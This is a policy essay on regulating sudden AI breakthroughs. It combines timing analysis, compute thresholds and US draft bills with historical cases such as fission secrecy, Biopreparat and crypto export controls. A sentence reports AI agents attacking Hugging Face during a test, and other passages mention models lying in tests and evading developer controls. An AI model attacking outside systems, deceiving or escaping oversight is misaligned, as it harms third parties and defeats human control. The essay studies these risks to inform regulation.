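Even when a regulator knows who trained a model and on which chips, nobody knows everything the model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem". It notes that a model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, while particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, but nobody can test a general model on every possible task.

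Tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, gives the example of lying. If a model lies once in a hundred tests, it can lie, but if it never does, the testers have learned only about those hundred situations. If a model lies in one conversation out of 10,000, a hundred representative tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, while a million users with one conversation each would encounter about a hundred lies. ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release, so public use can reveal within a week behavior that months of testing missed.

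Containment still works here if the company hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights.

### An ability added after training

A model can also pass its tests honestly and become more capable later. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways this happens. Customers train the model further on their own data, or connect it to a search engine and a calculator. Users found that some LLMs solve problems much better when told to think step by step, which takes almost no effort.

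Such a technique may work on many existing models at once, including downloaded copies. It requires no new training run, so a compute threshold does not catch it. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their risk assessments when they learn something significant about a released model. The developer can then tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on copies people have already downloaded.

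### A result its finder keeps secret

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, an early LLM. DeepMind announced a better one, Gopher, in December 2021, but its documentation suggests that DeepMind had developed it a year earlier. During that year, anyone judging the race by public announcements would have overestimated OpenAI's lead.

Secrecy makes a discovery harder to detect but easier to contain. Byrnes thinks that once the new method appears, the only realistic way to slow down deliberately would be for one group, far in the lead, to keep its algorithms secret and use the extra time for testing. Even this would gain months at best, and rivals might steal the result or find it independently.

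A government that learns of a secret result also has trouble restricting research without drawing attention to the result. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes an imaginary history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If Szilard does not explain the danger, few colleagues will stop publishing. If he does explain it, he spreads the secret. Even if he persuades the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, it cannot give its reasons, so physicists who have lost their jobs try to guess the secret, and some succeed. Scientists abroad discover it anyway. An emergency rule against one AI technique would similarly show everyone which technique to investigate.

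### The timing condition

Even a regulator that can detect and contain a breakthrough has to do so in time. It prevents the harm only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce < time to danger*,

where every period counts from the discovery, and the three on the left follow one another.

Suppose a company's new model has a dangerous ability. The regulator takes one month to notice it, and officials take two months to agree on a response. If they then need a new law, they might wait another 18 months for it to take effect, as they would for most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress. The whole process would take 21 months. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. If the dangerous ability spread at that pace, a model with that ability would be available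 for anyone to download about 18 months before the rule took effect.

If the regulator has a standing emergency power that lets its orders take effect at once, the total falls to three months, which is still no shorter than the lead. Officials therefore have to decide faster too. If the law already specifies what evidence justifies an order, and officials need only two weeks to decide, the total falls to about six weeks, leaving another six weeks to spare. But if the regulator takes three months to notice the ability, an emergency order will come too late however quickly officials issue it.

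Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how long AI capabilities took to spread, though they do not present these examples as typical. None was a catastrophe, but they show how much the time available to regulators can vary.

| Original model | How the capability spread | Time taken | 21-month response | Six-week response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (realistic faces) | Its maker published it | Immediate | Too late | Too late |
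| LLaMA (an LLM) | Users leaked the weights | About 1 week | Too late | Too late |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers imitated it for under $600 | About 3 months | Too late | In time |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind built a better model | About 7 months | Too late | In time |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein structures) | Researchers reproduced and published it | About 2 years | Barely in time | In time |

The three-month lead applies to ordinary progress, in which many companies follow similar methods, and may not hold for a breakthrough. A simple idea could spread within days of publication, while competitors might need years to reproduce one that depended on unusual data or an enormous computing cluster.

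Danger may also arise before anything spreads, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. When the threat is loss of control, the time to danger can be close to zero, so only precautions taken before the run can help.

### Waiting for a Sputnik moment

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argued that a clear sign of danger would come too late for governments to start negotiating strict limits. They defined an "AGI Sputnik moment" as an achievement that convinces both the public and policymakers that useful human-level AI is possible in the short to medium term. Some countries might then want a ban, but others would see the benefits and hurry to develop the technology. Negotiations would move slowly while the technology advanced quickly, and each country's gains would make it less willing to stop.

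They allowed one exception. If severe technical bottlenecks appeared after the Sputnik moment, governments might have time for treaties like those on nuclear weapons. Even then, like Koonin, they expected cheating to be hard to detect. They also thought a failed ban could be worse than none, because it would slow the work somewhat but move it to countries less concerned with safety.

A ban before the Sputnik moment seemed equally hopeless to them, because nobody could separate dangerous research from useful software. An inspector would have to decide, for example, whether to stop a hedge fund's programmer from replacing a simple statistical formula with machine learning. A workshop of about a dozen experts had recently failed to agree on tests for progress towards AGI.

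Goertzel and Pitt were developing an open-source AGI system that a ban would have stopped, but their argument about speed has held up fairly well. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was perhaps the closest thing yet to a Sputnik moment, and four years later the binding federal bills in the United States are still pending. Their argument about where to draw the line has held up less well. A compute threshold can separate the largest training runs from a hedge fund's software without a definition of AGI. This approach fails only if a discovery makes small runs dangerous.

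### Discovery as a matter of chance

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", he writes. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not. He considers it luck that a nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to produce.

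Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that someone, somewhere, finds an AI method too cheap and powerful to contain. The chance of at least one such discovery in twenty years is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If government restrictions halve the amount of research, and the yearly chance falls in proportion to 1%, the twenty-year chance drops to 18%, and it takes about forty years to reach 33%.

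Restricting research can therefore delay an accidental discovery but not rule it out. The value of the delay depends on what happens in the meantime. Bostrom writes that a period of vulnerability ends when protective technology becomes affordable. If safety researchers learned within twenty years how to control whatever the new method produced, the drop from 33% to 18% would be a lasting gain. If they never learned, slower searching would mostly postpone the problem.

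Halving the search worldwide would also be difficult. A rule that halved the work of half the world's researchers would lower the yearly chance to 1.5% and the twenty-year chance to 26%, and the reduction would be smaller if some of them moved abroad. AI that does research raises the chance of a breakthrough. If it doubled the yearly chance to 4%, the twenty-year chance would be 56%, and halving the search would only bring it back to 33%.

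### How much warning there would be

Most discoveries in AI have needed a great deal of compute to become powerful. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, in 2017, but ChatGPT came out five years later, after many larger training runs. A regulator that had overlooked the original paper could still have seen the data centres. As long as this pattern holds, a regulator can miss a discovery and still notice the danger, because the large training runs come afterwards.

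Progress is also usually continuous. A new method tends to work badly at first, and a company with a huge cluster can get an inefficient version working before anyone finds an efficient one. The brain evolved through many small changes, each useful, which suggests that engineers copying it would pass through useful intermediate stages too. They might combine an early version with LLMs, and the results would show up in products and tests.

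Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits. Exceptions in the essay include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. But Byrnes argues that progress is gradual only if something slows it down, and cannot see what would slow a brain-like method once it worked. An early version missing an essential part might do nothing that LLMs did not already do better, so nobody would pay attention until it was nearly finished.

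This objection is weaker than Byrnes suggests, since inefficient algorithms are a plausible bottleneck and making them efficient could take years. Still, gradual progress helps a regulator only if it gives enough warning. Byrnes allows up to two years from when the method still looks irrelevant to the arrival of superintelligence. A 21-month response would fit within that period only if the regulator began while the method still looked irrelevant. A few months' warning would be enough time to use an existing regulatory power, but not to pass a new law.

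### Rules that leave room for surprise

Regulators can set a threshold below the level they think dangerous. If models built with today's methods become dangerous at around 10²⁶ operations of training compute, a threshold of 10²⁵ would still catch a dangerous run after a discovery that made training up to ten times as efficient. At the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites, ordinary progress would use up that margin in just over two years, so officials would have to keep lowering the threshold. No practical margin would cover the method Byrnes expects, which would need a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022. A threshold that low would catch large numbers of harmless projects.

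A capability trigger avoids this problem by applying to any model that can do some dangerous thing, however little compute went into it. It works for methods nobody predicted, provided someone tests the model for the right ability. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations. Smaller steps would probably make each surprise smaller and give evaluators a chance to revise their tests, though they would not prevent surprises.

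Senate negotiators want the government to have a standing power to block AI models, alongside a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

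The 72-hour deadline shortens only part of the detection time. Evaluators would assess each company periodically, and if they came every six months, an ability that appeared at a random moment would go unassessed for three months on average. That is as long as the whole lead in the earlier example. The list of causes again depends on lawmakers knowing what to look for, since a danger from any other cause would not count, however large. The word "imminent" may also force officials to wait until the danger is close. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

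A broader emergency power would let regulators act faster, but they would stop harmless models more often. Congress could limit the harm from those mistakes by making emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless evaluators confirmed the danger. Such an order would work well when a model that one company still hosts shows an alarming ability. It would do very little about a cheap method that its discoverer had already published. Bostrom thinks protection against discoveries of that kind may have to be in place beforehand, and the protection he describes is real-time surveillance of everyone in the world.

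## Historical cases: earlier attempts to control dangerous research

Leo Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's imaginary history, really did try to keep a discovery about nuclear energy secret, and he nearly succeeded. Since then, scientists and governments have tried to control work on nuclear materials, altered DNA, biological weapons, dangerous viruses and cryptography. The results depended largely on what they restricted, how they checked compliance, who could get round the restriction, and what happened when someone made an unexpected discovery.

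### Nuclear fission and the secrecy plan of 1939

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, were looking for new heavy elements when they found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard had worried about such a reaction since 1933. In 1935 he had suggested that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another, but his British colleagues found scientific secrecy alien.

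Early in 1939 he tried again from New York. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs the plan from private papers and interviews. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Nobody could inspect a laboratory, so the plan relied on trust and on the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly every important American physics paper.

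Leading physicists in Britain and the main American groups agreed to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. It had already reported in March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard had written to Joliot in February and promised to cable if the Americans decided on secrecy, but weeks passed and no cable came. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot that month. He said he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy, so the French had reason to think he would publish first.

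Joliot believed in open science, and his French team feared losing the credit and the money for developing nuclear power. A news release had also given them the false impression that Americans had already published the same result. Their cable called the secrecy proposal "very reasonable" but too late. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an agreement whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US account of the bomb project, likewise attributes the early push for secrecy to a small group of foreign-born physicists.

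On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Joliot's refusal partly fits Carlsmith's stag hunt, because a letter from Fermi, or from another leading American, might have persuaded him that the others would comply. But the plan would probably have delayed German research only briefly. German chemists had discovered fission, and Joliot, Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr all doubted that anyone could keep the next steps from them.

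### The secrecy that worked in 1940

By 1940 Europe was at war, and American physicists had begun to change their minds about secrecy. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi wanted to publish and lost his temper when Szilard objected, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to keep the measurement secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it.

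In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also split. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. But on 15 June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process, because they had not seen its connection with fission. A research review board could easily miss a dangerous result in the same way, since it depends on researchers knowing which of their results are dangerous.

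Protests over the Berkeley paper helped settle the argument. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee to read papers on fission before publication, and journal editors agreed to send them in. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on the subject, without government involvement. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

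The full response came about 18 months after the discovery of fission, too late to stop Britain and Germany from starting work but early enough to hide the results on carbon and plutonium. Weart suggests that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is hard to test because the German project also lacked money and materials. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that prominent names had vanished from American journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

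### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq

After 1945, too many people understood fission for secrecy to be enough, so governments turned to controlling nuclear materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to count uranium and plutonium and compare the totals with each country's records. About 190 countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept these inspections.

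President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. Inspections are part of the reason, but so are American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme. Koonin thinks the treaty system worked only where the United States and its allies put sustained pressure on particular states.

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors visit the sites it had declared. Through the 1980s it also ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same research complex the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors' job was to check Iraq's declarations, and they had little power to look for anything Iraq had left out. One of the programme's enrichment methods used large electromagnets. The United States had tried this method during the Second World War, abandoned it as inefficient and declassified most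 of the details, and few outsiders expected anyone to revive it.

Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let them inspect almost any site. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them test the environment for traces of undeclared work. Countries can choose whether to sign it. According to Koonin, North Korea and Libya also evaded inspectors for a time.

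Iraq got round the rules without a breakthrough, by using an old method that a rich country would have considered wasteful. An AI regulator could miss a similar evasion if it looked only for the most efficient way to train a model, because a state that badly wanted a model might accept a much worse method.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop some kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, but to put off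 the most dangerous experiments.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. Institutions must follow them as a condition of receiving NIH money for this research. Each institution must now register a biosafety committee, update its membership every year, and report significant accidents or violations within 30 days and some laboratory exposures immediately (NIH, 2026). The committees are local, so most decisions come from people who know the work but also share an employer with the researchers.

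The guidelines did not apply to private companies without NIH money, although many followed them voluntarily. Researchers could also go abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy with recombinant DNA, without his university's approval. NIH found out and took away part of his funding. NIH could penalize Cline because he still depended on American grants, but it had no such power over Soviet scientists, who had continued working with recombinant DNA during the 1974 pause.

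Later discoveries made the rules less necessary. Experiments suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria survived poorly outside the lab and that many of the original fears were exaggerated. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s, which it could do without a new law from Congress. A statute written in 1975 might have kept harmless research under tight control for decades, so Scherer's argument for leaving technical details to an agency also applies to removing rules.

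The guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, including unmodified disease agents, while removing paperwork for low-risk work. Instead of sending NIH a yearly list of committee members, institutions would give a written assurance of compliance, which would require NIH's approval and last four years.

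People often cite Asilomar as a model for AI, and it shows that researchers can organise a short pause when they expect to resume. It is weaker evidence that a pause prevents disasters, because the experiments turned out to be safer than Berg's group had feared. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its 189 member countries have agreed not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It allows research for defence and other peaceful purposes, but this research can look much like weapons research from outside. The convention has no inspectors, though a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

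The Soviet Union had helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention. Around the time it took effect, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Its staff worked on turning anthrax, smallpox, plague and the Marburg virus into weapons. The discovery of recombinant DNA led Soviet scientists to tell their leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. This made cheating more attractive just as the country was promising to give up biological weapons.

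In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The programme had continued for nearly two decades after the treaty came into force.

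Soviet secrecy worked better than Iraq's because nobody had the power to inspect Soviet laboratories. Mistrust also contributed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating as well. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969 but had no convincing way to prove it. Inspections could have reassured honest officials on both sides, though the Soviet military might have wanted the weapons anyway.

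Companies that make DNA to order can now screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin warns that AI is weakening this check, because biological models may help people design sequences that screening databases do not recognise. Coverage is also incomplete. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the executive branch has designed a workable system for federally funded science and that Congress still has to extend it to other buyers.

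### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, virologists give a pathogen new or stronger traits, such as the ability to spread more easily. They hope to learn which natural viruses could cause a pandemic. This work resembles AI capability research more closely than weapons work does, because the people who do it usually have good intentions and expect useful results.

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. US government advisers first recommended publishing the two papers with some details removed. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes the meeting at which this compromise was no longer possible and the advisers had to choose between full publication and none. They supported publication. Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012, planning to stop for 60 days, but the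 pause lasted about a year.

In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 projects with affected experiments, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a new review system. Agencies had to refer a proposal to an HHS panel if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

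The system had several weaknesses. HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could interpret the same proposal differently. The funding agency did not have to follow the panel's advice. The rules excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous, and barely covered privately funded research.

The panel had reviewed three proposals by September 2022 and, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), four by July 2025. Researchers changed three of the projects to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous.

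Dividing one number by the other would overstate the share of dangerous research that escaped review, because many projects on the longer list study a pathogen without making it more dangerous and would not have needed the panel. NIH's infectious-disease institute also lets researchers remove the risky part of a proposal before it reaches the panel. The published figures don't show whether there were only four referrals because officials missed dangerous work or because scientists stopped proposing it.

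The government has a separate programme that registers and inspects laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens. Officials told GAO that adding the virus that causes COVID-19 to the programme's list would have burdened the hospitals and testing centres responding to the pandemic. The law let HHS waive the requirements in an emergency, but for 60 days at most. HHS therefore had to choose between slowing the medical response and leaving some research on the virus without this oversight. Regulators with a list of dangerous AI abilities could face the same choice if a new dangerous ability appeared in a model that millions of people already relied on.

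### The gain-of-function rules of 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the White House extended special review to more pathogen experiments, though the new rules were narrower than a proposal from the previous year (Science, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter control, gave the rules an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research.

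Agencies had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy. On 5 May 2025, the month their time ran out, President Trump ordered a replacement and a suspension of funding in the meantime. NIH began suspending projects in June. The deadlines for the new policy then passed with no policy issued, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still paying for risky work on viruses.

The replacement came on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the ban. An independent panel reviews borderline projects, ideally within 90 days,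 and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless.

The policy also requires researchers whose work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition to stop at once and tell their institution and funding agency within 24 hours. This is much faster than waiting for a periodic review, and it puts the duty on the people most likely to notice. Those people also lose the most by reporting, which is presumably why the policy adds audits and penalties. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

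The ban does not stop scientists who have only private funding. If they work at an institution that takes federal life-science money, the institution must report their work but need not stop it. The government says it would need a new law to stop such research everywhere. The ban also does not cover most purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, but it applies once a federally funded researcher plans to make one. A laboratory could therefore lawfully do much of the intellectual work before reaching the restricted step.

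Officials planned to start enforcing the policy in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the kinds of research the policy covers would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Lipsitch thought the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Defining the covered research is still the main problem after more than a decade of debate.

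### Export controls on cryptography

The US government classified cryptography as a munition in 1954 so that American intelligence could keep reading foreign messages. Exporting it without permission became a crime, like smuggling weapons. The controls were fairly easy to enforce while encryption required specialised machines, which a few companies sold to armies and governments. Of the five cases, these controls are the closest to a restriction on software, although cryptography is not an existential danger.

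In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. The following year, three researchers at MIT developed a practical system, known as RSA. Public-key cryptography later made secure online shopping possible. British intelligence had already discovered the general concept in 1970 and a version of RSA in 1973, and kept both secret until 1997. The work did not leak, but outside researchers discovered RSA independently within about four years.

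By the 1990s ordinary computers could run strong encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The export rules covered software files but allowed printed books, so supporters later published PGP's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption, since American law did not bind them.

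American companies could generally export software with encryption keys of only 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a French student tried enough of them to break a message in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. Each additional bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys allowed within the United States were far beyond the reach of such a search. Because the export limit was fixed, exported software became less secure as computers got faster. In 2015, 15 years after the government had dropped most of the controls, researchers found that many websites still supported the old weak keys and that attackers could exploit them.

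In 1993 the government also proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while letting officials listen with legal authority. Companies and civil-liberties groups opposed it, a researcher found a flaw in it in 1994, and the government had abandoned it by 1996. That year a federal court in California sided with Daniel Bernstein, who had been told as a graduate student that he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish his encryption code. The court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2000 the government lifted most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption, and a few months later an appeals court also recognised code as protected speech.

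The controls had some value to the government because they probably delayed the worldwide spread of strong encryption by several years, during which intelligence agencies could read more messages. They collapsed when the restricted product changed from a machine into text that anyone could copy and that businesses needed. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would face the same practical problems and probably a similar court challenge. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on such a challenge.

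### What made compliance more likely

The table treats the two nuclear efforts separately because one restricted knowledge and the other materials.

| Case | What was restricted | Check on compliance | Who got round it | Effect of a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Publication | Trust, then review before printing | Joliot's team refused in 1939 | Fission left little time to agree |
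| Nuclear safeguards, from 1957 | Materials and plants | Inspectors | Iraq, North Korea, Libya | Little; Iraq revived an old method |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Some experiments | Local committees, grant conditions | Cline; Soviet scientists | Risks looked smaller, so NIH relaxed the rules |
| Biological weapons, from 1975 | Weapons development and stocks | No inspectors | Soviet Union | Genetic engineering made cheating more attractive |
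| Gain-of-function, from 2014 | Federal funding | Agency reviews, later audits | Private funding mostly outside the rules | The COVID-19 virus did not fit the existing list |
| Cryptography, 1954–2000 | Exports | Licences | PGP users, foreign sellers | Public-key methods created mass demand |

Restrictions held best when few people could do the work. In 1940 a single committee could cover American fission research because nearly all of it passed through a few laboratories and journals. The training of frontier models is similarly concentrated for now, but research on algorithms and work with models whose weights are already public are much less so.

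The need for physical materials helped most in controlling nuclear weapons. Advanced chips, which governments already try to control, are a partial equivalent for AI, although Koonin thinks AI lacks the physical chokepoints that make nuclear inspection possible. Inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel, but a kilogram of enriched uranium always has the same potential, while a chip can do more each year as algorithms improve.

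Researchers' consent mattered in the two voluntary efforts that worked, the American censorship of 1940 and the pause of 1974. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that some AI researchers would accept limits. But even consent from most of the field may not be enough, since one leading laboratory in Paris ended Szilard's plan.

Scientists in those two cases also gave up little by complying. Physicists could still expect credit for their discoveries, and most of the biologists waited only about seven months before they could resume work under new precautions. AI companies would give up far more in a long halt to research. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of models is closer to what the biologists accepted, but AI companies would have to repeat it for each new generation, whereas the biologists waited once.

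Scientists' willingness to accept censorship can change quickly. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed it six months earlier. But it took the fall of France to change opinions that much, and a regulator cannot count on an event alarming enough to persuade people but mild enough to leave time to act.

### Research that never took place

These five cases are too few to show which feature matters most. Four features that a case either has or lacks can combine in sixteen ways, so five cases leave at least eleven combinations unobserved. The features also tend to occur together. The censorship of 1940 involved few participants, willing researchers, little burden and a war, so nobody can say whether it would have worked if any one of these had been missing.

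The choice of cases also affects the result. Historians write more about restrictions that caused a dispute, a scandal or a famous meeting than about rules that everyone quietly followed. Adding human reproductive cloning would make restrictions look more effective, because many countries banned it and nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Heritable changes to human embryos would have the opposite effect, because the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had produced gene-edited babies despite a broad scientific consensus against it.

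Even the cloning example is hard to interpret. Perhaps the bans worked, or perhaps cloning a person is difficult and few people want to do it. The absence of an experiment doesn't show whether a restriction prevented it or nobody would have run it anyway. Hidden violations can also make a restriction look successful. In 1978, anyone judging the Biological Weapons Convention from public evidence could have concluded that the Soviet Union was complying, when it was secretly violating the treaty.

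None of the five cases directly tests whether regulation can prevent an existential catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. The absence of an engineered pandemic might be due to good rules, luck or a smaller danger than people feared. COVID-19 does not help decide between these explanations, since its origin is still disputed and, as GAO notes, some laboratory changes to a virus may be indistinguishable from natural ones. AI adds a difficulty that the earlier cases lacked, because a restricted AI system could speed up the research that gets around the restriction.

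Better records would make future cases easier to judge. If an AI regulator counted the projects it refused and those that companies withdrew or redesigned, researchers could at least estimate how much work the rules had changed. US health agencies already report some results of their pathogen reviews to the White House, but GAO found they do not share key parts with the public. In January 2026, GAO recommended that HHS publish more, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

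## Measurements and forecasts: whether regulators can see a breakthrough coming

A regulator that has only a few months to respond to a discovery needs a measurement that changes before the danger arrives. Lawmakers in Europe and California chose training compute. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed pretraining loss, and Anthropic prefers to add tests of finished models. Forecasts of the breakthrough itself have a mixed record.

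### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. President Biden had used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, when no publicly known model had reached it.

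A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because the total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. For example, 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A cluster of that size costs billions of dollars, so universities and most start-ups fall below a threshold set there. Inspectors can check a developer's figure against its chips and its electricity bill. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, so lawmakers could use compute as a rough proxy for danger.

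That relationship weakens as methods improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* summarises work from December 2025 by Ho and colleagues, which compares models across many tests. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 10²⁵ after about fifteen months. By about March 2028, a model below Europe's threshold could therefore match one that only just crossed California's in December 2026. At the slower rate that Carlsmith cites, this would take about 27 months.

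A fixed compute threshold might miss leading developers if they don't keep using more compute. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had assumed much larger training runs. A regulator therefore cannot rely on public estimates and has to get the number from the company.

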